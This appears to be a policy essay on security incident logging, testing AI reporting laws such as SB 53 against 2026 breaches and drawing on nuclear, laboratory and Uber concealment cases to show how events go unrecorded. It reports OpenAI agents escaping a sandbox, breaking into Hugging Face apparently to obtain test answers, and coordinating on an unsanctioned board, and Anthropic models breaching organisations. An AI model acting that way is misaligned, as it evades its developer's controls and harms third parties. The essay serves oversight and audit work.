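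In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what developers had published and found no framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. These companies may have had unpublished internal procedures. The comparison also predates SB 53's start date and the breaches of 2026, so some of them may have adopted a framework since.

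The commitments the institute found were mostly about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to tell a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither commitment would require the company to record a stolen password or a failed alarm.

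OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. These plans commit it to responding to incidents, which a company can do well without keeping a record that outsiders could check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access to models. The institute could not establish how they use the agreement.

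Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer synthetic media services to remove illegal content, keep records of it and report it to the authorities. A developer could comply fully without recording any failure to protect its model weights.

### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more powerful unreleased one.

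OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test and without anyone telling them to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

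SB 53 was the only one of the state laws in force in July, but the other two share its definition, so they would lead to the same result. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. The fourth is harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, all of which an incident must meet. The table follows their analysis, except that the last cell adds an argument from the text of SB 53.

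| Element | Why the breach may not count | Why it may count |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts in July did not show that they tried to hide it | They got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information |
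| It happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | It happened during a test of hacking ability | The test covered set tasks in a closed environment and was not designed to produce an attack on a real company |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt, which is a long way from mass casualties | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk |

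Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the breach. They consider the second element arguably met and the third the hardest to satisfy. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local, goes further and treats the breach as outside the law. It reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks passing such a narrow law was a mistake.

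The contrary reading is stronger than this suggests, at least on the third element. The breach only has to demonstrate an increased risk of a catastrophe, even if it came nowhere near causing one. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and its opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that concerned the legislature. On this basis, a court could well decide that hundreds of agents escaping a sandbox and attacking a company had demonstrated such a risk.

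Deception seems the bigger obstacle. An agent can break through a barrier without deceiving the person who built it. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. This makes it easier to argue that they subverted OpenAI's controls, but it does not show that they deceived anyone. Without evidence that they hid what they were doing, the better reading is probably that SB 53 did not cover the breach.

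If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had to report to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August, 15 days after it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Whether it did is unconfirmed. Its public statement on 21 July would not by itself have met this requirement.

It is also unclear whether EU rules required a report. A break-in at another company sounds like a "serious cybersecurity breach", which would have required a report within five days, but that category may cover only breaches of the developer's own systems. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before release. That could exclude the unreleased model, though not necessarily GPT-5.6 Sol.

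OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would cover some near misses, as it does in the nuclear log rule. But OpenAI asked for monitoring, and a developer could monitor its models without keeping a permanent record of what it found.

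### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

The deadlines in these laws start only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. In at least two of the three cases below, reaching that point took more than a week.

| Incident | When it began | When the developer discovered it | When the developer disclosed it | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
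|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 9 days | 1 day |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August, exact day unconfirmed | 10 September, to the government | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April, exact day unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 30 July, to the public | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The first two Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI realised that its agents, which were in a test that OpenAI had set up, were probably behind it.

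The Medicare portal belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about that incident 84 days after it happened. A report on 10 September would have met SB 53's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have passed by 3 September at the latest, assuming OpenAI understood what it had found. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia anyway, because ordinary reports go to California's emergency office.

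Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest breach was in April, between 91 and 120 days before the public heard about it. Without the date of discovery, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was slow to notice the breach or slow to disclose it. A log entry like a nuclear plant's would settle this, because it gives the dates of both the event and its discovery.

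These cases are probably not typical, because the developers eventually found them and chose to disclose them. Any incidents they missed would have even longer delays. But the cases suggest that finding incidents sooner would make more difference than shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and the state laws set no time limit for finding them.

A log of harmless failures would also help investigators after a serious breach. Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to say, among other things, whether it had seen similar incidents before that should have warned it of the risk. If OpenAI had recorded every earlier attempt by an agent to leave its sandbox, including the failed ones, it could answer from the log. Otherwise the answer depends on what staff remember and which files still exist.

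### Audits and the White House accord

From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Auditors might not look at incident records, because in the earlier version of the law the audit covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would have to assess the developer's internal controls, and could ask for incident records to check that the developer was following its own framework. But the auditor could not criticise the developer under this law for failing to keep a log that neither the law nor the framework required.

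California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed two bills in September 2026 that created a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* in the newsletter AI Central. It is unconfirmed whether the bills give auditors any right to see records of minor failures.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A thorough auditor would probably ask for a list of security failures, but the published accounts of the accord do not mention a duty to keep one. No regulator could fine a company for refusing to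 show such a list.

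## How internal procedures keep events out of the record

A legal duty to keep a log doesn't ensure that events get into it. Somebody has to notice a failure and report it, a supervisor has to accept that it matters, and the person who writes the entry has to tell the truth. An event can be left out at any of these steps because someone hides it or because staff follow procedures that exclude it.

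### Eighteen minutes recorded as nine

At 6:10 a.m. on 25 May 1996, the security computer failed at the New Jersey site that houses the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants. Under the site's procedures, guards had ten minutes to put substitute measures in place. A guard reached post 127 at 6:28, after 18 minutes, but the arrival time in the incident log was 6:19. The NRC's *EA-97-351* (1998), a letter to the plants' owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, explains how the wrong time got into the log.

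The guard reported his arrival time to an operator in the alarm station. Other security staff warned the supervisor who created the log entry that guards might have missed the deadline. The supervisor telephoned the operator, who said they had met it. He recorded the operator's account, which was more convenient, without finding out whether it was right. The supervisor and the operator both worked for Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards.

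The NRC concluded that both had acted wilfully. The owner accepted that the entry was wrong but said it could not conclude that anyone had meant to falsify it, and blamed poor leadership for a decline in the security department's culture. The NRC thought weak leadership had probably contributed but kept its finding. It considered a $55,000 fine but proposed none, because the owner's staff had found the error and the company had acted promptly to correct the causes. The letter deals with two matters, and the notice about the log is numbered EA 97-422.

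The two men gained very little by recording a false time, because the site's procedures also required a late response to be entered in the same log. Today a late response would require a call to the NRC, so a supervisor in the same position would have a stronger reason to record the false time of 6:19.

### Where an event can drop out

In 1989, only two years after the log began, the NRC raised concerns about "various failures to log or report security incidents" at the Cooper plant in Nebraska. The table follows an event from the person who notices it to the final entry. None of the signs in it proves that anyone hid anything, so the last column gives an innocent explanation for each.

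| How the event drops out | What an inspector could see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | Clinic, alarm or access records show something that the log does not | The event was outside the rule |
| A supervisor screens it out | Staff describe failures that are not in the log, and the site has no file of rejected reports | Staff misremember |
| Someone relabels it as maintenance or a test | Repair orders for locks and alarms have no log entries; a "test" has no plan written before it | The part was due for replacement |
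| Staff date the discovery late | Discovery falls on the day of a complaint or a reporter's call | Staff really did learn of it then |
| Staff merge it with other events | One entry covers "several occasions" without giving their dates | The failures had one cause, and the dates are in another file |
| It stays with a contractor | The contractor has disciplined guards for events that the log omits | The discipline concerned lateness or dress |
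| Lawyers restrict writing | The entry stops changing on the day the lawyers take over | A restricted file holds the rest |
| Someone falsifies the entry | Response times bunch just inside the limit | Guards are good at meeting it |

Some signs of poor recording appear only when an inspector reads the whole log, such as a cluster of entries just before an audit. If 40 of a site's 60 entries for the year fall in the two weeks before an audit, staff may have tested more equipment than usual, or they may have been writing up old faults. Comparing the event and discovery dates should help show which.

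A long run with no logged failures can also be a sign that events are being left out of the record. If a site normally logs two failures a week, and failures are independent of each other, a given four-week period has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of having none. A new alarm system might have reduced the number of failures, but a new supervisor might also have discouraged staff from logging them.

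### Nobody recognises the event

On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University was exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a serious, flu-like illness, when she leaned into a chamber to clean it. Neither she nor anyone else noticed, so CDC inspectors who made a routine visit 13 days later could not have known about it. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, she fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. A state laboratory confirmed the *Brucella* infection on 16 April, about nine weeks after the exposure.

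The university could hardly have recorded the event before then, but it waited another year to report the infection. The rules required it to report immediately. University officials later accepted blame for the delay, according to the Sun Journal.

A second group of cases was harder to recognise. The university regularly tested the blood of staff who worked with the bacterium that causes Q fever. Raised antibody levels suggest that someone has been exposed, but don't show when or where. Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* describes how a clinic told the university in April 2006 that three researchers had tested positive. The university sent the CDC nothing until 24 April 2007, after CDC inspectors had found the clinical records.

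University officials then began to doubt that the exposures had happened on their premises. One of the researchers had recently worked in a Chinese laboratory where the bacterium was present, and another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier. The doubts were reasonable, but the university should have raised them in 2006, in a record that someone else could check. GAO recommended in 2009 that the government develop a clear definition of exposure, which would have made such disputes less likely.

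As a further explanation, a university official said that until April 2007 the university's health policy had not required staff to report a mere exposure. If so, an employee could have followed the policy and still kept a reportable event from the CDC.

When GAO visited in November 2006, its staff asked a meeting that included all the key officials who knew about the incidents whether any worker had been exposed to a listed pathogen. The officials did not disclose any of the incidents, although the state laboratory had confirmed the *Brucella* infection seven months earlier. The policy does not account for this omission. In 2007 the university's biosafety officer said that he had investigated the *Brucella* case and written a report. The copy GAO received was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain why. The CDC also found that the university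 had failed to report missing vials and animals.

A laboratory's injury files can help an inspector find exposures that nobody has recognised. KentWired's *Texas A&M failed to report safety problems in lab, documents show* reported that Texas universities had recorded dozens of needle pricks, splashes and inhalations over several years, while the CDC had learned of only 15 exposures to select agents since 2006. The recorded injuries involved other diseases, such as tuberculosis and HIV, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An inspector could still use such records to check what was in the syringe each time someone was pricked.

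### A supervisor screens it out

In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues who appeared to be asleep on duty. He recorded them on four dates between March and August, and one recording shows five guards. They were in the ready room, where guards who are not on patrol wait in case of an attack. Exelon owned the plant and Wackenhut supplied the guards.

According to the NRC (2007), the guard showed his recordings of other guards to a maintenance technician at a children's baseball game in April. The technician told him to inform his security supervisor. The next day the technician raised it with his own supervisor, who gave the same advice. In mid-June the guard told a field supervisor, who passed the information and the names of the guards to a lead supervisor. Later that month two supervisors told the guard to stop bringing video devices into the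 protected area. On 10 August he filmed three more guards.

The supervisors did not act on what the camera had recorded, although a site programme required them to deal with reports of tired or inattentive guards. They acted instead on their concern about the camera itself, which may have been justified because the camera could be a security risk. With several guards inattentive at once, the plant had fewer people ready to respond to an attack than it needed.

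Other guards had seen the same thing, but only one of them told inspectors he had reported it. Several said that supervisors discouraged them from raising concerns and that they feared the consequences. Surprise checks were also difficult because the room was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which reviewed the agency's handling of the case.

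In March 2007 a former Wackenhut manager also wrote to the NRC that guards were napping and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. The NRC's regional office passed his concerns to Exelon but left out the radio checks and his suggestion to monitor the ready room, where guards waited. Exelon's two investigators therefore concentrated on the guard towers and never visited the ready room. They interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team in the recordings.

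The investigators also searched the plant's corrective action program and other reporting channels. They found nothing to confirm that guards were tired or reluctant to report problems, and Exelon gave this as one reason for rejecting the complaint. This was poor evidence, because guards who are reluctant to report problems file few reports. Anyone who uses a log to check whether staff are logging events can make the same mistake.

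Exelon told the NRC on 30 May that it could not substantiate the concerns, and the NRC closed the file on 22 August. On 10 September a television reporter called to say he had a video.

When a supervisor rejects a report in conversation, an inspector cannot see it, but the inspector can ask for a list of rejected reports. If a large guard force has no such list, the site either logs every report or keeps no record of those it rejects. Interviewing a few guards from every shift should help show which is true.

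### The event gets another name

A technician who finds a broken lock may replace it and close the repair order without telling the security department. The repair order is accurate, but security never learns that the door was unsecured. This is probably the most common way for events to go unlogged, because it requires no bad intent and saves everyone time. It is also one of the easiest to detect, by comparing repair orders with the security log.

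Calling an event a test hides it better, because a real test can look exactly like a real failure. The best check is to look for a plan, written beforehand, that names the door, the time and the person responsible. At an AI lab the label may be accurate. The 2026 breaches described earlier began during tests of the models, so staff could have filed them as test results.

Uber provides the best-documented example of relabelling. In November 2016 two hackers told the company they had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. It also had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

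The label was useful to Uber because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating its security after an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the commission only ten days before the hackers made contact. Uber did not disclose the later breach until November 2017, under a new chief executive. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2025. Sullivan argued in his defence that the payment had protected users' data and that others at Uber, including an in-house lawyer, had known about it.

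Bug bounties are useful, and companies often pay strangers for reporting flaws. But a payment may have been a ransom if it was far above the programme's normal range, or if the demand for money came before the report of the flaw. An inspector could look for both signs.

### Late dates and merged entries

Exelon's *AR 00673505 Report* (2007), Peach Bottom's corrective action program entry on the inattentive guards, gives 20 September 2007 as both the event date and the discovery date. But the guard had made his last recording on 10 August, his supervisors had known since June, and the NRC had told Exelon's management about the reporter's call on 10 September. An inspector who read only this form would conclude that the plant had discovered the problem on the day it happened.

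The person who filled in the form may have entered the day the concern reached them. The description refers to a concern that guards "were allegedly observed to be inattentive", so they may have treated the allegation as the event. This could well have been an honest choice, but it left about three months out of the record. The form also refers only to "occasions", without giving their number or dates.

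Sometimes a written procedure starts the clock late. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists a 2015 case at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had 15 minutes to assess a reactor leak and declare an emergency. Susquehanna started the 15 minutes when operators failed, or expected to fail, to stop the leak, rather than when the leak passed the emergency threshold. The rule concerned reactor safety, but a security department could read its own deadlines the same way, and every shift would then report late without anyone having to lie.

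The NRC's 1987 guide allowed merged entries only if they listed each date. Without the dates, a reader could mistake twelve failures for one and assume that a repair had worked when it had failed eleven times. After NRC inspectors found violations in 1997 at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, its operator told the agency that security staff now logged every badge termination, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's library catalogue. This suggests that they had not always done so.

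### The event stays with a contractor

Wackenhut had its own scheme, Safe-2-Say, for staff to report concerns. In April 2007 its head office investigated two complaints of unacceptable behaviour by guards at Peach Bottom and found that several guards on another team had at first lied to the investigators and tried to cover up what had happened. According to the NRC, the company disciplined several of them for this and for not reporting a safety concern.

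This should have been important evidence for Exelon's investigation the following month. Exelon's staff reviewed Safe-2-Say investigations and Wackenhut's disciplinary records but found nothing to confirm that guards were reluctant to report concerns. The files may have been incomplete at that stage, or the investigators may have treated the April cases as a discipline problem that the contractor had already solved.

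If contract guards watch most of a site's doors but employees of the site's owner first noticed almost all the failures in the log, the contractor is probably not reporting some events. An inspector can check this only if entries name the person who first noticed the failure, which the US nuclear rule does not require.

### Lawyers restrict what staff write

On 18 September 2007, eight days after the reporter's call, Exelon decided to have outside lawyers take over its investigation. Companies often do this when they expect a penalty or a lawsuit. In the United States, communications made to obtain legal advice are usually confidential, so lawyers prefer staff to write little and to send them whatever they do write.

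Legal confidentiality protects a lawyer's advice but not the underlying facts, and it does not cancel a duty to keep a log. But a guard who hears "don't put anything about this in writing" may also stop making log entries. Nothing in the NRC's findings suggests that this happened at Peach Bottom, where the entry in the corrective action program is dated two days after the lawyers took over.

An inspector usually cannot read the lawyers' file but can see where the ordinary record is incomplete. Suppose a March entry still lists the cause as "under investigation" in December, although the site replaced all its card readers in June. Somebody evidently learned the cause and did not write it in the log.

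### Somebody writes something false

A falsified record often describes a check that nobody carried out. The NRC's list includes several cases:

- At San Onofre in California, a contract fire specialist repeatedly falsified fire-watch sheets between April 2001 and December 2006.
- At Sequoyah in Tennessee, staff initialled fire patrols in October and November 2012 that they had not made. The patrols were a substitute for fire protection equipment that was out of service. The NRC proposed a fine of $70,000.
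- Also at Sequoyah, a contract security supervisor falsified an inventory form to hide that nobody had verified the inventory.

The fire patrols are the closest parallel to a security log, because they were compensatory measures, like an officer posted at a door with a broken alarm. The log entry for that alarm may record that the officer stood there all night. But an NRC list of findings about guards includes several who were inattentive while posted as a compensatory measure. In such a case, the entry could give the correct name and times even though the door had no effective protection.

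Managers can also falsify the checks meant to catch this. In January 2011, less than four years after the ready room scandal, a supervisor at Peach Bottom twice failed to enter a security post to see whether the guard was alert, according to TMIA's *Security Falsification Violations Reported At Peach Bottom Nuclear Plant*, a campaign group's copy of an NRC text. In rare cases false records lead to criminal convictions. The NRC (1987) told all nuclear plants about two former contract security employees at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania who had been convicted over falsified training records.

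The best evidence against a false entry is a record that the writer doesn't control. In the Peach Bottom case, NRC inspectors obtained the card-reader histories for the dates of the recordings, along with forms from patrols of vital areas. If a patrol form puts a guard at a door at 3 a.m. but the reader there shows no badge between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., the discrepancy needs an explanation. Real patrols start at slightly irregular times, so a month of rounds all logged as starting exactly on the hour should also be checked.

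### Silence outside and gaps inside

The New York Times reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023 and stolen details about the design of the company's technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

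OpenAI decided not to disclose the intrusion outside the company, but whether an organisation discloses an event is separate from whether it logs it. It isn't known whether OpenAI wrote a record that an inspector could have read later. The company didn't hide the breach internally, since it told its whole workforce at a staff meeting, but a meeting isn't a record.

| Case | Record inside the organisation | When outsiders learned of it |
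|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | An entry dated three months after supervisors knew | From a television reporter |
| Texas A&M | Clinical records from 2006 | About a year late |
| Uber | Internal notes, with the payment labelled as a bounty | A year late |
| OpenAI | Unknown, though staff and the board were told | From a newspaper, more than a year later |

An inspector with access to the files could have found the Texas A&M and Uber cases, and CDC inspectors did find the Q fever results that way. At Peach Bottom before September 2007, the best evidence was on a guard's own phone and camera, so inspectors checking the plant's records would probably have found nothing.

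Deciding whether to disclose an event can be difficult, because an early announcement may help other attackers or spoil a police inquiry. Neither risk justifies leaving the event out of an internal log. However, people who hide an event from outsiders can end up hiding it from their own colleagues too. When Uber's new chief executive asked in 2017 about a hack the year before, he received a summary from which Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had removed the fact that the hackers had taken personal data.

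### Why people leave events out

Events that staff hid and events that a procedure left out need different remedies, because punishing staff will not correct a bad definition and a better form will not prevent deliberate concealment. The kinds of events missing can help distinguish the two causes. A bad procedure omits routine events as readily as embarrassing ones, while someone hiding events leaves the routine ones in the record. Texas A&M seems to have had both problems. Its health policy excluded all cases of exposure alone, and its officials also failed to mention a confirmed infection when GAO asked.

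Fear of blame is the best-documented motive. GAO reported a general belief that a worker who catches a laboratory infection is almost always at fault, so that neither the worker nor the laboratory wants publicity. The institution may also fear that its funders will suspend the research.

Staff also notice what happens to colleagues who speak up. The letter about the false log entry also dealt with a Wackenhut guard at Salem and Hope Creek. Labor Department officials had found that he had been discriminated against for raising safety concerns, although a final decision was pending. In 2017 a contract worker at the St. Lucie plant in Florida submitted a condition report and soon afterwards lost an assignment at another plant. The NRC found that a company executive had deliberately discriminated against the worker and proposed a fine of $232,000, over three times the fine for the false fire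 patrols at Sequoyah. At Peach Bottom, the guard who made the recordings lost his access to the plant on 17 September 2007 because of "trustworthiness concerns and procedure violations". Exelon may have had grounds for removing his access, but other guards could easily have concluded that reporting was dangerous.

Contracts create a second motive to keep events out of the record. After the scandal, Exelon replaced Wackenhut's guards at all ten of its nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*. The NRC proposed fining Exelon only $65,000, so the contractor probably had far more to lose than the plant's owner. Exelon had good reason to replace the guards, but other contractors would have learned that one bad episode at one plant could lose them the business at all ten. An owner can reduce this problem by writing a contract that penalizes late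 and missing entries but not honest ones.

Bonuses tied to low counts could have a similar effect, although the NRC did not blame them for the failures at Hope Creek or Peach Bottom. If a contractor earns a bonus for logging fewer than five failures in a quarter and has logged four by mid-February, it will lose the bonus if it logs another before the quarter ends. Supervisors can avoid this without falsifying anything by deciding that each doubtful case doesn't need to be logged. An inspector might notice that the quarterly totals are often four and rarely five.

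Unintended suppression has more ordinary causes. Replacing a switch may take five minutes and writing the entry half an hour, usually at the end of a shift. Staff also tend to send a problem to whoever seems responsible for it, as the technician's supervisor did at Peach Bottom. This was encouraged by the NRC's own rules, under which staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the plants concerned. Under the same rules, staff were not supposed to refer allegations against a plant's management, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the regional office had done so.

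Regulators can also reward honesty. The owner of Hope Creek avoided a fine partly because its own staff had found the false entry, which gives other companies a reason to audit their logs. Leniency toward the company is a weaker incentive for an individual guard, who may lose a job whether or not the company pays a fine.

### When screening is justified

A serious argument for screening reports is that nobody will notice the entry that matters if every flickering light and sticky door is logged with the same prominence. Suppose a site's staff make 1,000 reports a year, of which ten are serious. A manager who reads them all will find one serious report in every hundred. If a supervisor first rejects 95% of the harmless reports and wrongly rejects one of the serious ones, the manager receives about 59 reports, nine of them serious. That is roughly one in seven, and the manager will probably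 read them more carefully.

Regulators face the same problem. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) mentions that one regional office held about 350 meetings in 2007 to review allegations. An engineer there asked the inspector general's staff how many times the agency should review the same unsubstantiated claims. The question was fair, because each review takes inspectors away from other work.

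The NRC office had sensible reasons for giving the former manager's letter a low priority. The letter contained no names or dates, and it claimed that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers, which seemed unlikely because a tower holds one guard more than 40 feet above the ground. The agency had also investigated a similar claim in 2005 and found nothing. The review team doubted that more questions would have changed the outcome. There is some support for this, since even after the video came out, guards from the filmed team told inspectors they knew nothing.

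But the office did not contact the letter's author, because he had asked it not to and it did not want to discourage other informants. He later told the inspector general's staff that he could have named guards who would confirm his account. In September the television reporter gave even less detail, saying only that he had a video of inattentive guards. The office held a meeting the same day and treated the claim as potentially significant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General called the two responses inconsistent. The video was better evidence, but the office reacted before anyone there had seen it, so the prospect of publicity may have influenced its response.

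Screening is justified for deciding how urgently to act and who needs to know, but not for deciding whether any record survives. In the example of 1,000 reports, the site can tolerate overlooking one serious event in the first sorting if it keeps all 941 rejected reports, each with a line giving the reason and the name of the person who decided. Somebody from outside the department can then reread a sample. If the site discards the rejected reports, the serious one is lost, and nobody can find out how often the supervisor is wrong.

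Keeping rejected reports also affects how reviewers judge the next one. When the letter arrived in March 2007, the NRC's files already contained three allegations from 2005 of fatigue, retaliation and sleeping in the towers among the guards at Peach Bottom. The engineer who reviewed those allegations admitted that he may have taken the new letter less seriously because its author's earlier complaints had not been substantiated. He could instead have read the file as a sign that the earlier inquiries had missed something.

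## Testing whether a log is complete

A short security log can mean that a site has few failures or that its staff record few of them. Suppose two AI labs each log 12 failures in a year. One had 15 failures and recorded 80% of them, while the other had 120 and recorded 10%. The log alone doesn't show how many failures occurred or what share staff recorded. If the second lab began recording half of its 120 failures, its log would grow from 12 entries to 60, and its security would appear to have become much worse.

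To tell the two labs apart, an inspector needs evidence of events that does not come from the people who keep the log. The inspector can check other records, send in a separate team of reviewers, or stage failures and see whether staff log them.

### Matching the log against other records

Reconciliation means comparing the log with records made for other purposes. Nuclear plants must already keep many suitable records, and an AI lab should have similar ones.

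| Record | What to look for | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Door records | A door held open; an exit with no entry | Someone who followed a colleague both in and out |
| File-access records | An account that read model weights after its owner changed jobs | Copying by someone who was entitled to read them |
| Alarm histories | An alarm that was out of service | An alarm that failed without sending any signal |
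| Repair tickets | An urgent repair to a lock, camera or account permission | A fault that staff fixed without opening a ticket |
| Guard rosters | An extra officer posted at a door; a shift with too few guards | A guard who was present but asleep |

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a period, such as three months, and take each record directly from the system that produced it. If the security department prepares the extracts, it may leave something out.
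2. Decide from the site's security plan which events belong in the log. Doing this before opening the log makes it harder to explain away each mismatch later.
3. List the possible events in the other records and look for entries with the same place, equipment and approximate time, allowing for clocks that disagree.
4. Give doubtful matches to two people who judge them separately.
5. Ask the site to explain every event that has no entry. Some will fall outside the rule or appear in another file.
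6. Work backwards, looking for traces of each log entry in the other records.

The fourth step matters because a wrong match makes the log look more complete than it is, while a missed match makes it look less complete. In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden and Ozonoff (2008) had to match two sets of records on injured American workers. They automatically accepted a match if eight details agreed, such as the worker's surname and the date of injury. This produced 90–95% of their matches. Software ranked the remaining candidates, and two people decided which were genuine.

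Suppose an inspector finds 50 relevant repair tickets at an AI lab. Of these, 30 describe events that belonged in the log, and 21 of those events have entries. The log is then 70% complete for events that led to a ticket. It could be much less complete for events that didn't, such as a visitor entering without an escort.

The sixth step gives a rough idea of the size of this blind spot. If 15 of the log's 60 entries left no trace in any other record, the other records missed a quarter of the events that staff noticed. They probably missed at least as large a share of the events that staff did not notice. A single fault can also leave gaps in both the log and the other records. A dead badge reader creates no door records, and if nobody notices that it is dead, nobody logs the failure.

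### Estimating what both sources missed

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population without counting every animal. For example, they catch 60 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 40 fish and find marks on 24. Since 60% of the second catch is marked, the 60 marked fish are probably about 60% of the lake's population, so the lake has about 100 fish.

The same reasoning applies to a log. Suppose an AI lab's staff logged 60 security events last year. Reviewers who have not seen the log search the lab's records, interview staff, and find 40 events, 24 of which are in the log.

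| | Reviewers found it | Reviewers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not in the log | 16 | Unknown | Unknown |

The staff and reviewers found 76 different events between them. To estimate the total, statisticians usually prefer the Chapman formula to the simple calculation for the fish, because it is less biased in small samples and still works when the two lists have nothing in common:

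Total = (60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (24 + 1) − 1 ≈ 99

About 23 events therefore escaped both the staff and the reviewers, and the log is about 61% complete.

This estimate is imprecise. The standard variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 81 to 118 events, so the log could be from 51% to 74% complete. The interval is also unreliable when few events appear on both lists. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, estimated the number of suicides in Cambodia in 2012 from reports in two newspapers. The newspapers reported 158 deaths between them, but only 12 appeared in both. The Chapman estimate was 534, with an interval of 300 to 769 from the standard formula. Simulating the counts thousands of times instead gave an interval of about 360 to 940.

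#### Why the estimate usually flatters the log

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that reviewers are as likely to find an event that staff logged as one that staff did not log. This is rarely true, because some events are easier for everyone to notice.

The lab in the example could have had 140 events, of which 40 were obvious and 100 were subtle. Staff logged all the obvious ones and a fifth of the subtle ones, which makes 60. The reviewers found half the obvious ones and a fifth of the subtle ones, which makes 40. The overlap is 20 obvious events and, if chance alone decides which subtle events each group finds, four subtle ones. These numbers match the table, but the log is only 43% complete. Both groups found the obvious events more easily, which raised the overlap even though the reviewers did not copy from the log or talk to the staff.

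This dependence can be measured with an odds ratio, which here is the odds that reviewers find a logged event divided by the odds that they find an unlogged one. A ratio of 1 means the sources are independent. The table shows how the lab's result changes at higher ratios.

| Odds ratio | Events missed by both | Total events | Completeness of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 99 | 61% |
| 3 | 69 | 145 | 41% |
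| 5 | 115 | 191 | 31% |

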